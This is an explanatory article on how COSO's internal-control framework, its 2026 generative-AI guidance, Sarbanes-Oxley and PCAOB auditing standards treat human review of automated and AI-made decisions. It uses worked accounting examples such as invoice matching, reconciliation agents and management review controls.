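# Human oversight of automated decisions under COSO and similar internal-control frameworks

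## What is internal control, and where do people come into it?

Internal control is the process through which an organisation's board, management and staff get reasonable assurance that the organisation will meet its objectives. Most of it is routine, such as counting a shop's till at closing time, requiring two signatures on a charity's large cheques, or locking a bank account after several wrong passwords. COSO's *Internal Control — Integrated Framework* (2013), the best-known standard on the subject, gives this definition and applies it to three kinds of objectives: operations (running the business efficiently and protecting its assets), reporting (producing reliable figures and other information) and compliance (obeying the law).

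Reasonable assurance is less than certainty because people misjudge things and make slips, managers can override the controls they are responsible for, colleagues can collude, and some events are outside anyone's control. COSO attaches no percentage to "reasonable" and leaves management and the board to judge how much control is enough. But it does specify that internal control is "effected by people", so manuals, forms and computer systems alone do not constitute it.

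COSO is the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, a private American body. According to COSO, it began in 1985 as the sponsor of a national commission on why companies publish fraudulent financial reports. The commission's first chairman was James Treadway, a former member of the Securities and Exchange Commission. COSO's five sponsors are the American Accounting Association, which represents accounting academics, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, Financial Executives International (FEI), the Institute of Management Accountants and the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA).

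The commission reported in 1987. In an anniversary discussion (COSO, 2015), David Landsittel, a former COSO chair, recalled the gap that the framework was meant to fill. External auditors, internal auditors and finance executives each had their own pronouncements on internal control, and a company had no single benchmark for judging its own system. The accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand wrote the framework between 1989 and 1992, with input from more than a thousand people. Larry Rittenberg, another former chair, thought it had less early effect on business than COSO had hoped. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the managements of public companies to report on their internal control over financial reporting (ICFR). COSO's framework was the most comprehensive one available. COSO revised it in 2013 and applied that edition to generative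 AI in February 2026, without proposing a new model (COSO, 2026).

The framework has five components. In a company that buys from suppliers they might look like this:

- Control environment: the finance director lets nobody skip the checks at year end, even for a favoured supplier.
- Risk assessment: managers work out how the company might come to pay an invoice twice, or pay a supplier that does not exist.
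- Control activities: a clerk compares each invoice with the order before paying it.
- Information and communication: the warehouse tells the accounts department what has arrived.
- Monitoring activities: somebody checks every few months that the clerk really does compare.

Under COSO, a system of internal control is effective only if all five components are present, working, and operating together. If a company's director can order the clerk to ignore an invoice check, the company's internal control is not effective, even if the check itself is faultless.

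### One payment and its controls

Suppose that a company orders 200 chairs at $150 each, $30,000 in all. The chairs arrive, and the supplier sends an invoice for $33,000.

The accounting system compares the invoice with the order and with the warehouse's record of what it received, a check accountants call a three-way match. The difference exceeds the company's tolerance of 2%, or $600 on this order, so the system blocks the invoice and adds it to a list of exceptions. A clerk rings the supplier, learns that somebody used the wrong price list, gets a corrected invoice and approves the payment. At the end of the month a manager compares spending with the budget and asks about anything odd. Some months later the internal auditors pick a sample of payments, perhaps including this one, and test whether the match, the approval and the monthly review happened as company policy requires.

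The match and the clerk's approval are preventive controls, because they act before the money leaves. The monthly review is a detective control, because it finds errors afterwards. COSO defines a detective control as one that works after the initial processing but before the ultimate objective has concluded, for instance before the company issues its financial reports. A manager who finds an overpayment in the monthly figures can't stop the payment but can still correct the accounts. COSO adds that the critical part of either kind of control is the action somebody takes, so a manager who notices an odd figure but doesn't ask anyone about it has not performed a control.

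Companies usually want both preventive and detective controls, and the balance between them matters. COSO's companion volume of worked examples describes a university that relied too heavily on detective controls. Its staff spent much of their time fixing errors from earlier in the process, which made processing slow and error-prone. The remedy was to move checks to the start, some automated and some approvals by people.

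Controls also differ in precision, meaning how small an error they can catch. If the company in the example spends $2 million a month, an overcharge of $3,000 is 0.15% of the total, and a manager reading monthly totals will not see it. COSO gives a similar example of a purchasing manager who reviews every purchase above $1 million. This review limits the company's exposure to large errors but leaves every smaller purchase unexamined. An automated comparison with the price file covers every order, and a supervisor reads the list of differences, so a reviewer's seniority is a poor guide to how much a review will catch.

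The match is an automated control, and the monthly review is a manual one. Many controls combine the two. For example, software lists the blocked invoices and a person works through them. COSO considers automated controls generally more reliable than manual ones because they are less exposed to human judgement and error, provided that the company also controls the technology itself (who can change the program, for example). In the companion volume, management considers automated controls wherever the systems allow and uses manual ones to fill the gaps.

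That volume also gives an example of where the preference does not apply. When deciding which account reconciliations to automate, a company called Gentry looks for simple, high-volume, low-value transactions with little room for fraud and no significant judgements or estimates, and it leaves the rest to people.

In 2013, COSO accepted that even payment approvals could be automated. In its example, the system approves an invoice for payment if the unit cost falls within a preset tolerance of the cost on the order. It flags only invoices outside the tolerance for investigation, so a clerk would never see the others. People still play a part earlier in the process, by choosing the tolerance and keeping the price file correct.

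### Dividing the work

Suppose the clerk could also add suppliers to the system, enter orders and record deliveries. He could invent a supplier, order chairs from it, record their arrival and approve the invoice. The three-way match would pass, since all three documents would agree.

Segregation of duties prevents this by dividing a task so that no one person can both cause and conceal an error. The University of Northern Iowa's *Segregation of Duties (SOD)* lists the main duties to keep apart as custody of an asset, approval of transactions that affect it, and recording of those transactions. For purchasing, *Why Segregation of Duties is Essential for Internal Control* (2024), from New Jersey's society of certified public accountants (NJCPA), recommends that whoever raises an order should not approve it, whoever approves it should not start the payment, and whoever starts the payment should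 not hold the cheques.

Automation creates another duty to separate, setting the tolerance, which is easy to overlook. A person who can both approve invoices and raise the tolerance from 2% to 20% can let the $33,000 invoice through without it appearing on the exception list.

Fraud is still possible under this arrangement because two people can collude or a senior manager can override it, as COSO acknowledges. Small organisations may also have too few staff to divide the work. COSO gives the example of Luther Optical, a manufacturer with two purchasing staff, each of whom can prepare, authorise and issue orders up to $5,000 without prior review. The company relies on checks by other people instead. For example, a payables clerk matches invoices to orders and deliveries before payment, and the controller, who heads accounting, reads a report of all inventory purchases priced more than 10%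 above the current average cost.

Dual approval is a related control in which two people take the same step, each examining the same payment before it goes out, whereas segregation of duties gives different steps to different people. The value of dual approval depends on the second person forming their own view, which is hard to document. According to the Massachusetts Comptroller's *Fraud Awareness Spotlight*, a written or system record that at least two individuals took part in a transaction is enough to show segregation of duties. Such a record is good evidence that nobody acted alone, but much weaker evidence that the second person read the invoice.

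### Who answers for what

The people involved in the controls on a payment have different roles, and the Three Lines Model is the usual way to classify them. The IIA announced the model in July 2020 as an update of the older "three lines of defence" (IIA, 2020).

People in first-line roles run the process, as the clerk and the payables manager do in the example. People in second-line roles help manage the risks by providing expertise, monitoring and challenge. For example, a compliance officer might question whether 2% is a sensible tolerance. The third line is internal audit, which gives the board and management an independent view of whether the work of the first two lines is adequate and effective.

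The IIA stresses that the lines are roles rather than departments, so one person may hold both first-line and second-line responsibilities. It adds that second-line staff are never fully independent of management, whatever their reporting lines, because their work feeds into management's decisions. Internal audit, by contrast, answers to the board, makes no management decisions, and does not give assurance on anything it runs or has recently run. For example, an internal auditor who was in charge of the matching system last year should not give assurance on it this year.

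The IIA says responsibility for managing risk always remains part of first-line roles. The model was not written with AI in mind, but the natural reading is that a payables manager who has software approve payments instead of the clerk is still responsible for them.

### Three kinds of automation

"Software" has so far meant a fixed rule, and accountants trust automated controls largely for that reason. The most important property for control is that the same input reliably gives the same output.

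| Kind | Example with invoices | Same input, same output? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based automation | Approves an invoice within 2% of the order | Yes, until somebody changes the rule |
| Statistical model | Scores how far an invoice resembles past frauds | Ordinarily yes, until somebody retrains or replaces the model |
| Generative AI | Reads the supplier's emails and explains the price difference | Not reliably |

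Rule-based automation follows instructions that a person wrote out in full. A statistical model applies patterns that software has extracted from past cases. Generative AI, which produces new text, images or code, is also a statistical model, but it usually composes its answer piece by piece with an element of chance, so two runs on the same invoice can differ. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett, Eulerich and colleagues, 2026), the guidance that COSO commissioned, takes as a premise that generative AI is "probabilistic, not deterministic" and does not measure how often its answers vary. This variation matters in practice because the guidance lists matching supplier invoices to purchase orders, the control in the example, as one use of generative AI.

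The difference affects what an auditor can conclude from a test. If the 2% rule blocks a $33,000 invoice against a $30,000 order, it will block the same invoice tomorrow unless someone changes the rule. With a statistical model, the auditor can repeat the result but has to test many cases to learn how often the score is wrong, and has to test again after each retraining. With generative AI, a correct answer today is only evidence of how the system tends to answer. A repeatable result can still be wrong, as when a rule with too high a tolerance allows the same overpayment every time.

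An automated decision is one that software makes or largely determines, by any of these means. Examples include a payment that goes out because the invoice fell within 2%, and a payment that a clerk approves because the screen recommends it and he has no other basis for deciding.

The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, meaning a person who checks or approves the software's output. FEI (2026) describes it as human intervention at chosen decision points to validate what the system produces. Emett and colleagues apply the term to anything from redoing the software's work in full to checking a risk-based sample of exceptions, so it covers both a clerk who repeats every match and a manager who looks at a few flagged invoices a month. One way to distinguish such cases is to sort reviews into tiers by depth.

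COSO's definition makes people essential to internal control, but its examples include software approving an invoice without human involvement. This leaves open which of these controls must remain with a person when software makes the decision.

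## What does COSO ask of people when a machine decides?

COSO's 2013 framework does not reserve any decision for a person. In *Principle 10*, the chapter on choosing control activities, COSO says managers should consider both manual and automated controls, but it sets no ratio between the two. It accepts that even companies with identical objectives and structures may have different controls, because different people run the companies and use their own judgement.

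COSO calls a transaction valid if it really happened and followed the company's procedures. Validity generally comes from authorisation, which COSO explains as approval by a person with the authority to give it. Yet one of its examples of authorisation is the system from the previous section that approves invoices within a tolerance, with no person involved. These passages are consistent if the manager who sets the tolerance has in effect approved, in advance, every invoice that will fall within it. COSO doesn't say this explicitly, but on this reading a person can authorise a class of decisions without seeing any of them.

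COSO favours automated controls less strongly where a decision requires judgement. Its companion volume describes the Judge Mint Company, which must estimate how much customer debt it will never collect. The accounting system supplies consistent figures on the age of the debts and customers' past payments, but people make the estimate. The treasurer reviews customers' credit information, the assistant controller approves adjustments for particular customers, and the controller judges whether the final estimate is reasonable.

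### Controls over the technology

That preference depends on the company controlling the technology itself, which is the subject of COSO's Principle 11. The necessary measures, which COSO calls "technology general controls", cover the computer infrastructure, access to systems, and how a company buys, develops and changes software.

For the company that ordered the chairs, this means somebody tests whether the three-way match blocks a $33,000 invoice before the match goes live. Only authorised staff can change the 2% tolerance, and somebody approves and tests each change. Somebody also checks periodically that people's access still fits their jobs. These controls shift people's work from individual invoices to the program that approves them. COSO does not require a person to carry out even these controls, because it allows technology general controls to be manual or automated. It says their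 rigour should depend on the complexity of the technology and the risk of the process it supports.

During the 2013 revision, some respondents asked COSO to cover particular technologies, such as cloud computing. COSO declined because it feared the framework would become dated. It has since addressed two kinds of automation in separate papers.

The earlier paper, *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Robotic Process Automation* (Eulerich, Gruene and Wood, 2024), lists 14 control requirements for software "bots" that carry out repetitive tasks by fixed rules, often through the same screens a clerk would use. The company should keep an inventory of the bots that run unattended and have a formal process for changing them. Whoever develops and tests a change should not be able to put it into live use. The paper also recommends regular tests, logs that let an auditor retrace what a bot did,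 and a backup plan for critical bots. It raises concerns about employees outside the IT department who build their own bots with little oversight. None of the 14 requirements calls for a person to review each of a bot's outputs. This is reasonable for software that follows fixed rules, because a company that controls the rules knows fairly well what the bot will do.

### What changes with generative AI

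Because generative AI's outputs vary, the main concern shifts from whether the system works as designed to whether its outputs are reliable, according to *Considering Recent COSO Guidance*, an article from TSCPA, a US state society of accountants.

In COSO's 2026 guidance, Emett and colleagues start from five characteristics of generative AI and draw a consequence for control from each:

- It is probabilistic and can be confidently wrong, so people should treat its outputs as claims that need validation.
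- It is dynamic. Models, prompts (the instructions given to the system) and source data change often, so checking has to be continuous or close to it.
- It scales easily, which applies to errors as much as to good work. Controls should stop a small error from spreading.
- It has a low barrier to entry. Staff can start using it without asking anyone, so the company has to govern who may build, deploy and use it.
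- It can help to govern itself, for example when a company compares the outputs of several independent models.

The first four characteristics give people more work, while the last relieves them of some. The authors think generative AI can carry out some monitoring and validation that would otherwise be impractical at scale.

They also say a company should decide whether generative AI is the right tool before turning to any of these controls. Fixed rules or older kinds of machine learning are sometimes more reliable and less risky. If a fixed rule such as a 2% tolerance is enough, replacing it with generative AI adds risk without any benefit.

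The 2026 guidance does not cover rule-based automation. Emett and colleagues say its principles often apply to other kinds of AI, but they don't address all of those explicitly. A statistical model that scores invoices for fraud therefore falls under the 2013 framework, and the 2026 guidance is a useful analogy.

### Boards, owners and reviewers

Most of the duties that the guidance gives people are separate from reviewing outputs. Suppose the company in the example now uses generative AI to match invoices to orders. Under Principle 2, the board must be able to see where the company uses such systems and what could go wrong. A committee from the legal, compliance, IT and risk departments might report to the board regularly. Those who oversee the system should be able to challenge assumptions, ask for independent validation and order corrections.

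Under Principle 3, the matching system needs a named owner who answers for its results and has the authority to make necessary changes. A payables manager who can't change the system would be its owner in name only. The company also assigns responsibility for the parts that shape the system's behaviour, such as its prompts and data sources, and specifies whom to tell when something goes wrong.

Principle 4 concerns competence. Most employees need to know what uses the company allows and when to raise a problem. Managers need to be able to interpret the model's performance figures, and the audit, compliance and risk departments may need to hire people who understand AI. Under Principle 12, which covers policies and procedures, the company writes down who performs each control and how. Those people should understand the risks of generative AI, identify errors and correct them where necessary.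 A clerk who approves matches but can't tell a good one from a bad one does not meet this standard.

Under Principle 5, on accountability, Emett and colleagues want companies to set staff objectives for accuracy, safety and compliance as well as for how widely people use AI, and to establish consequences for negligent oversight. A manager whose bonus depends only on the share of invoices the system handles has a reason to approve them without careful review.

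Under Principle 11, the company controls access to models, prompts and data sources, and approves and documents any change to them. An independent human or automated step then validates the change. The paper also applies segregation of duties to configuration, so whoever can configure the system should not also approve or review its outputs, just as whoever approves invoices should not set the tolerance.

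Principle 16 calls for monitoring. Staff regularly review the system's outputs for anomalies that nobody investigated in time and for patterns among the exceptions. These routine checks can miss model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy, so the paper also suggests separate evaluations, including tests on historical data, simulated attacks and reviews of how well people operate the controls.

Some of the metrics they suggest would reveal little about that last point. For forecasts and other judgements, one is the percentage of decisions with a reviewer's sign-off, and a reviewer who signs everything unread would score 100%. The percentage of summaries that needed correction during review is more informative because it records what reviewers found.

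When monitoring finds a deficiency, Principle 17 requires somebody to judge its severity, cause and extent and to tell those who can correct it. If the effects are material, the board or another governing body should also be told and given a plan and a timetable. Emett and colleagues add that "control failure" may need a new definition, because a probabilistic system will make some errors even when it works as well as expected. They suggest replacing a single pass-or-fail test with acceptable ranges for accuracy, bias, data leakage and other qualities, which means somebody has to decide how many wrong matches the company will tolerate.

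### Corroboration in proportion to risk

Principle 10 comes closest to specifying how much people should check. Emett and colleagues ask for human corroboration, or a human in the loop, that is "proportionate to the risk being addressed". They want companies to treat AI output as assertions that require evidence.

Corroborating a claim means finding support for it outside the claim itself. Suppose the system reports that the chair supplier announced a 10% price rise by email, which would explain the $33,000 invoice. A clerk who reads this explanation, finds it plausible and approves the invoice has reviewed the output without corroborating it. If she opens the email and compares the price with the contract, she has evidence. She might find that the email is about tables, or that the rise starts next year. The authors' working definition of AI reliance, which applies to controls over financial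 reporting, depends on a similar distinction.

They also suggest that a company can separate the AI's assistance from the authoritative decision in areas of "significant impact", such as business, legal or regulatory contexts. For example, the system might summarise a supplier's late deliveries and draft a case for ending the contract, while a manager with the authority to end it weighs the evidence and decides. The purpose is to protect against undue reliance on the system and a lack of professional judgement.

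Emett and colleagues write that this separation "can protect" a company, but they do not say that every significant decision must have it. They also do not define "significant". Almost anything a company does takes place in a business context, so managers have to decide for themselves which decisions count as significant.

To choose controls, managers should consider three factors:

1. The effect of potential errors.
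2. The speed at which harm can spread.
3. The difficulty of detecting the error, given that generative AI systems keep changing.

These factors can conflict. If the system pays one $3,000 invoice twice, the loss is clear, it does not spread, and the supplier's next statement will probably reveal it. If the system instead assigns delivery charges to the wrong account on every invoice, each error might be only $40, and no single invoice looks odd. But the errors accumulate, and a reviewer who reads a few invoices may assume the wrong account is company policy. The second problem needs more human attention, best directed at the rule that assigns the charges.

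One case study shows how hard omissions can be to detect. An accounting team used generative AI to record expected expenses from the pattern of past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the system failed to record the monthly expense. A reviewer of the system's entries would have had no entry to check for that expense. The team found the omission when it compared actual and expected figures at month-end. The omission delayed the closing of the accounts and contributed to a correction the following month. The team then added alerts for changes in billing patterns, and the controller now reviews the logic of the automatic entries at every close.

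In another case, an AI assistant suggested customer emails that occasionally included unpublished product plans. Nobody can reliably recall a sent email, so checking it afterwards would do little good. The company added safeguards, including a block on sending drafts externally without human review.

Emett and colleagues do not weight the three factors or combine them into a score. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* adds a further consideration: how far the AI's outputs drive or influence decisions and automated processes. This is useful because the same output can need different treatment depending on how it is used. A forecast of chair sales that a manager reads as background carries less risk than the same forecast fed straight into the ordering system.

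The guidance doesn't say directly whether "proportionate" can mean no human check at all. It lists human review as one of five approaches to validating AI, alongside methods that software can carry out. The right combination depends on the risks, the purpose of the control, the complexity of the system and the other controls in operation. The examples suggest that an individual output can take effect without anyone reviewing it, provided that people do enough work before and after it.

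### Human checks by type of use

Emett and colleagues classify generative AI by what it does in a process, because product names and vendors change too quickly. They distinguish eight "capability types", ranging roughly from data capture to decisions and conversation. An appendix suggests risks, controls and metrics for each. The table below lists the controls that involve people. The last profile in the published appendix has the same heading as the one before it, but covers human–AI collaboration.

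| Capability type | Example | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Data extraction and ingestion | Extract details from customers' emails | Review fields with low confidence scores; carry out a dual review of each new template before use; recheck extracted data against the source from time to time |
| Data transformation and integration | Put products from several online shops into standard categories | Own the rules and formally approve changes; involve several departments where the results affect reporting or compliance |
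| Automated transaction processing and reconciliation | Match supplier invoices to orders | Decide the exceptions; jointly approve changes to settings; redo reconciliations by hand from time to time |
| Workflow orchestration and autonomous tasks | Run reconciliations and assign the follow-up work | Jointly approve changes to how the system directs work; audit where it sent the work |
| Judgement, forecasting and insight | Predict customer demand | Have a qualified reviewer check all material outputs; record disagreement among reviewers; investigate large differences between forecasts and results |
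| Monitoring and continuous review | Look for signs of equipment failure in sensor data | Put changes to the detection logic under dual control; review the quality of closed cases |
| Knowledge retrieval and summarisation | Condense new privacy regulations | Review summaries meant for strategic or external use; check samples against the sources |
| Human–AI collaboration | Help a programmer to write code | Verify outputs before they enter official records; look for risky use in the logs |

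Emett and colleagues ask for dual review, dual control or approval by several people mainly when somebody changes a template, a setting or a rule. They seldom ask for two people to check the same output. This makes sense for systems that handle large volumes, because a mistake in a setting affects every invoice that follows rather than just one.

The table also recommends that people read the outputs themselves when the AI makes a material judgement, when its text will leave the company, or when its work will become part of an official record. For data transformation, it suggests automated tests of every rule and comparisons of the data before and after. A person reading converted records one at a time would be slow and might not notice a missing column.

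Many systems combine several types. A tool that reads an invoice, matches it to an order and explains the difference covers at least three. *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026), a commentary by the accounting firm KPMG, warns that a company that assesses each type in isolation may miss risks, such as errors that arise when one step passes information to the next. It advises managers to go back over the whole process.

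### An agent that posts its own entries

The guidance's fullest account of a machine acting alone concerns reconciliation, in which a company compares two sets of records that should agree. A generative AI agent compares the records and enters a match in the accounts if its confidence exceeds a validated threshold and the item triggers no policy exception. All other items go to a queue for a person.

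Suppose that the agent is matching money received in the bank to invoices the company has sent:

- A receipt of $12,400 quotes the number of an unpaid invoice for the same amount. The agent is confident and no policy stands in the way, so it posts the match.
- A receipt of $5,000 has no reference and fits two invoices equally well. The agent's confidence is low, and the item goes to the queue.
- A receipt of $8,000 fits one invoice exactly, but the customer is a firm that belongs to one of the company's directors. Company policy forbids automatic posting for such firms, so the item joins the queue despite the agent's confidence.

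The policy condition matters because confidence is only about whether the match is right. The company may still want a person to look at the transaction for another reason, such as a conflict of interest.

Emett and colleagues specify that items in the queue should come with enough context for a person to review them. For the $5,000 receipt, the reviewer would need to see both invoices and perhaps the customer's earlier payments. A reviewer who saw only the agent's preferred match and an "approve" button would have little basis for disagreeing.

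The strictest human control applies to the threshold itself. Suppose the queue grows long at month-end and the payables manager wants to lower the threshold to shorten it. Several people have to approve the change, and the company keeps a record of the evidence. Afterwards, staff check a sample of entries to confirm that the agent is still accurate, and the company continues to monitor its behaviour. The appendix lists "threshold creep" as a risk, meaning that a company lets the agent post more and more on its own through a series of small adjustments, each of which may look harmless when compared only with the one before.

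The weak point is an error that never enters the review queue. If the customer who sent the $12,400 typed the wrong invoice number, and that invoice happened to be for the same amount, the agent could post a false match with high confidence, and staff reviewing the queue would not see it. The example requires sampling only after the threshold changes. For ordinary months, the appendix adds that staff should periodically redo reconciliations by hand and track how often somebody has to reverse an entry. A company that copied the example but overlooked the appendix would have little direct evidence about the entries the agent posts in a normal month.

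The word "validated" is also important because a confidence score is itself an output of the system, and KPMG notes that companies will need to test such outputs. The guidance gives no figure for the threshold and no procedure for finding one.

### The Disappearing Clause

In a case that Emett and colleagues call "The Disappearing Clause", a global legal team used generative AI to find clauses in supplier contracts that allow termination "for convenience", meaning without having to show that the other side did anything wrong. In the team's tests, the AI was highly accurate on clean PDF files but much less accurate on scanned faxes.

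The team made changes at two points. When a contract came in, software now identified the type of document and measured the confidence of the extraction, and low-confidence faxes went to a person. Later, a reviewer had to confirm any extracted clause before anyone based a legal decision on it. This second check applies even when the measured confidence is high, because the company is about to act on the answer. It puts into practice the separation of assistance from authoritative decisions, since the tool finds clauses and people decide what they mean for the contract.

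As a third safeguard, the team checked performance every quarter. It found that a vendor's update to the text-recognition software had made the results worse, and went back to the old version within 24 hours. But with quarterly checks, a faulty update could stay in place for almost three months before anyone noticed. The team's own change controls might not help, since the vendor made the change.

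The second check is also limited, because it works better for clauses the tool finds than for those it misses. A reviewer can confirm a clause the tool found by comparing the extract with the contract. If the tool wrongly reports that a contract has no such clause, there is no extract to compare, and only someone who reads the contract will discover the error. Emett and colleagues don't say whether the reviewers did this. They name no company and give no accuracy figures before or after the changes, so the case shows how a team might arrange its controls but not how well they work.

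### How binding is the guidance?

The 2026 guidance lists "minimum control expectations" for each type of use, and COSO repeated the phrase in its announcement. A reader might conclude from this firm language that a company without the listed controls fails to meet COSO's standard.

KPMG, however, distinguishes COSO's frameworks, which go through a formal process and set authoritative expectations, from papers that help companies apply them, and it counts the 2026 guidance among the papers. KPMG considers it neither a new framework nor an update to the 2013 one, and says it does not establish required controls or list every risk or control a company might need. Deloitte similarly advises companies to treat the guidance as building on the 2013 framework, "not as a prescriptive rulebook".

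The guidance supports this view. It describes the examples in its appendix as illustrative, and a disclaimer states that regulators may take a different position and leaves readers to evaluate the information themselves. The most natural reading is that a company following COSO must still satisfy the 17 principles of 2013, and that the 2026 controls are suggested ways of doing so. A company may leave out a suggested control if it deals with the risk another way, and it may also need controls that the guidance does not include.

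The framework may change. In 2026 COSO began looking for a new chair, whose duties will include modernising its frameworks, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *COSO Begins Search for New Board Chair*.

COSO does not currently require a person to approve every output of an AI system. It does not divide human review into tiers, and it does not set a confidence score below which a person must step in, an amount of money above which a person must decide, or a minimum share of outputs to check. One company might have a clerk approve every invoice match while another has clerks see only the exceptions. Both could cite the 2026 guidance, as long as each could explain why its arrangement fits the size of the possible errors, how fast they would spread and the chance of finding them.

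## When does a human review count as a control in financial reporting?

At American public companies, a human review counts as a control in financial reporting if it can catch an error big enough to matter to investors and somebody else can confirm that it works. COSO lets companies decide how much their people check, but public companies have to defend that decision every year, many of them to an outside auditor.

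### How US law gives COSO force

Section 404(a) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires management to state in the annual report that it is responsible for internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), and to assess whether ICFR was effective at the end of the financial year. Section 404(b) requires the external auditor to report on the same question. Congress has exempted smaller public companies from section 404(b) but not from section 404(a).

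The Act does not mention COSO. Rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2003 require management to base its assessment on a "suitable, recognized control framework". The body that wrote the framework must have followed due process, including public consultation. The framework must be unbiased, relevant to ICFR, consistent enough to measure against, and complete enough to omit nothing that would change the conclusion. The SEC said that COSO's framework qualified, and gave a Canadian and a British framework as other examples. Companies in the United States usually use COSO's framework, but the law does not require it.

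Auditors follow AS 2201, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in the same Act to oversee public company auditors. They must use the same framework as management. They start from the financial statements, work out where a material misstatement could arise, and select the controls that address those risks. A misstatement is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

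For each selected control, the auditor tests the design (whether it would catch the error if people carried it out as intended) and the operation (whether they did carry it out). The auditor can question staff, watch them work, inspect documents or repeat the control, but questioning alone is never sufficient.

Many human reviews of AI output fall outside the auditor's work. A check that stops unpublished product plans from going out in customer emails may be valuable, but it does not protect the accounts. A check of the AI's invoice matches matters to the auditor if wrong matches could add up to a material error.

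### Reliance on AI output

COSO's 2026 guidance includes a working definition for this setting. According to Emett and colleagues, AI reliance occurs when management depends on an AI system's output as part of the evidence that an ICFR control is well designed or works. They give a pair of examples:

- **Reliance:** AI matches journal entries (the individual records in a company's accounts) to the supporting documents. Management reviews and approves the posting using only the AI's output.
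- **Non-reliance:** AI suggests the matches. The person responsible for the control redoes the match on all items or on a sample, and documents the review and approval.

A person approves the entries in both cases, so human approval alone does not determine whether a review counts as a control. The first reviewer knows only what the tool reports, while the second has looked at the invoices and delivery notes.

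Where management relies on the AI, the company should meet the same evidence standards as for any other ICFR control. It should document the prompt, configuration and model version, give a clear reason for its choice of samples, show how it resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to support the control's design and operation. Where management does not rely on the AI, Emett and colleagues accept proportionately less evidence.

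They also suggest an AI "bill of materials" for areas of significant impact, with logs of prompts, outputs, settings and plug-ins. These logs matter more than they would for ordinary software because running the same prompt again may produce a different answer. If an auditor asks in February what the reviewer saw in June, the saved copy may be the only proof.

The boundary between the two examples is less firm than it looks. Suppose the tool matches 4,000 entries a month and a clerk redoes 60 of them. The other 3,940 still depend on the AI and on an inference from the sample. Emett and colleagues class this as non-reliance, but an auditor would need to know whether 60 items are enough to reveal an error rate that matters. Later sections discuss sample size and Financial Executives International's framework for AI in these controls.

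### What makes a review testable

A "management review control" is a check in which a manager reviews a figure, report or estimate and follows up on anything that seems wrong. The PCAOB's main guidance on testing such reviews is *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013). It predates generative AI, but its questions apply equally to software-produced figures.

Suppose the company in the running example is listed, and an error of $300,000 would be material to it. Every quarter, an AI tool estimates what the company owes for goods received but not yet invoiced. In June the estimate is $640,000, and the controller reviews it.

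She first needs her own expectation. She takes the warehouse's list of deliveries without invoices, multiplies the quantities by the prices on the orders, and gets $850,000. If she had expected only "something like last quarter", $640,000 might have seemed reasonable. The level of detail also affects precision. Comparing totals can hide two errors that cancel out, so she also compares the figures supplier by supplier.

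She also needs to set a threshold for investigation before she sees the result. Hers is $50,000, so the $210,000 difference requires an explanation. With a threshold of $250,000, she would not have investigated it. The threshold should be well below the material amount because several smaller errors, in this account or across others, can add up to a material one.

The warehouse list must be reliable. If the AI tool and the controller both use a list that omits the last week of June, their figures will agree and both will be wrong. Someone therefore has to test whether the list is complete and accurate. The same problem arises if the controller gets her expectation by asking the AI tool for a second estimate, since the two answers may share a mistake.

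The reviewer's competence and authority matter too. The controller has to understand how deliveries get into the system and how the tool tends to fail, and she must be able to change the figure.

Finally, the controller has to record what she questioned and how she resolved it. She finds that the tool left out three deliveries worth $190,000 because the supplier had changed the format of its delivery notes. She corrects the estimate to $830,000, which leaves a difference of $20,000, below her threshold.

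The company could document this review in two ways:

| | Bare sign-off | Adequate record |
|---|---|---|
| Material reviewed | "June estimate" | The tool's saved output, prompt and model version; the warehouse list and the check of its completeness |
| Expectation | None | $850,000, with the calculation by supplier |
| Threshold | None | Differences above $50,000 |
| Questions raised | None | Why is the tool's figure $210,000 lower? |
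| Resolution | "Reviewed, OK" | Three deliveries missing, worth $190,000; estimate corrected to $830,000; $20,000 left unexplained |
| Reviewer | Initials | Name, position and date |

The controller may have done the same work in both cases, but an auditor can't tell from the first record whether she reviewed anything or only signed it. According to the PCAOB's alert, checking that somebody signed off a review provides little or no evidence by itself that the control is effective.

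The second record is also useful in a quarter when nothing goes wrong. If the tool's figure is within $50,000 of the controller's, the auditor can still repeat the controller's calculation and confirm that she would have noticed a larger difference. However many approvals a log contains, the auditor can't do this if the log doesn't record what the controller expected.

### What inspectors found

The PCAOB wrote the alert after its inspectors found the same weaknesses in many audits. In its 2010 inspections of large firms, which it reported on in 2012, it examined 309 audits that covered both the accounts and ICFR. In 46 of them (15%), the auditor had not obtained enough evidence for its opinion on ICFR. In 39 of those 46, the auditor also lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the accounts.

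Two of the most common causes were inadequate testing of management reviews and inadequate testing of the system-generated data and reports that controls depended on. These problems often occur together, because a reviewer's conclusion cannot be more reliable than the report she reviews.

The same criticism recurs in the PCAOB's more recent inspection reports on individual firms. Typically, the auditor tested a control that included a review but did not evaluate how the reviewer picked items for follow-up or whether the reviewer resolved them properly.

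These findings are about auditors and do not measure how often companies' own reviews fail. The PCAOB also tends to select riskier audits, so 15% is not an estimate for audits in general. But the findings show that even auditors often accepted weak evidence of a review, well before companies had AI output to check.

### Why auditors can test a rule once

The three-way match needs much less testing than the controller's review. An auditor can enter one invoice within the 2% tolerance and one outside it, and check whether the system approves the first and blocks the second. If the company also controls access to the program and changes to it, the results are good evidence for every invoice that the rule handled that year. A manual control needs repeated tests, because someone who performed it properly in March may have skipped it in April.

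AS 2201 also allows an auditor to carry the result into later years, a strategy known as benchmarking:

1. The auditor tests the automated control and so establishes a baseline.
2. In the following year, the auditor tests the general controls over program changes, access and computer operations.
3. The auditor verifies that the automated control has not changed since the baseline.
4. If all is well, the auditor can conclude that the control still works without repeating the original test.

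The strategy suits a control that corresponds to an identifiable program in an application that rarely changes, provided there is a reliable record of when the program last changed. The auditor still has to establish a new baseline from time to time.

Generative AI fits these conditions badly. Its behaviour depends on the model, the prompt, the settings and any documents it retrieves, so there may be no single program to identify. Any of these can change from month to month. Under AS 2201, purchased software is a particularly good candidate for benchmarking if the customer cannot alter its code. But the vendor of an AI model can change it even though the customer usually cannot. In COSO's case of the contract-reading tool, a vendor's update made the results worse without any action by the legal team.

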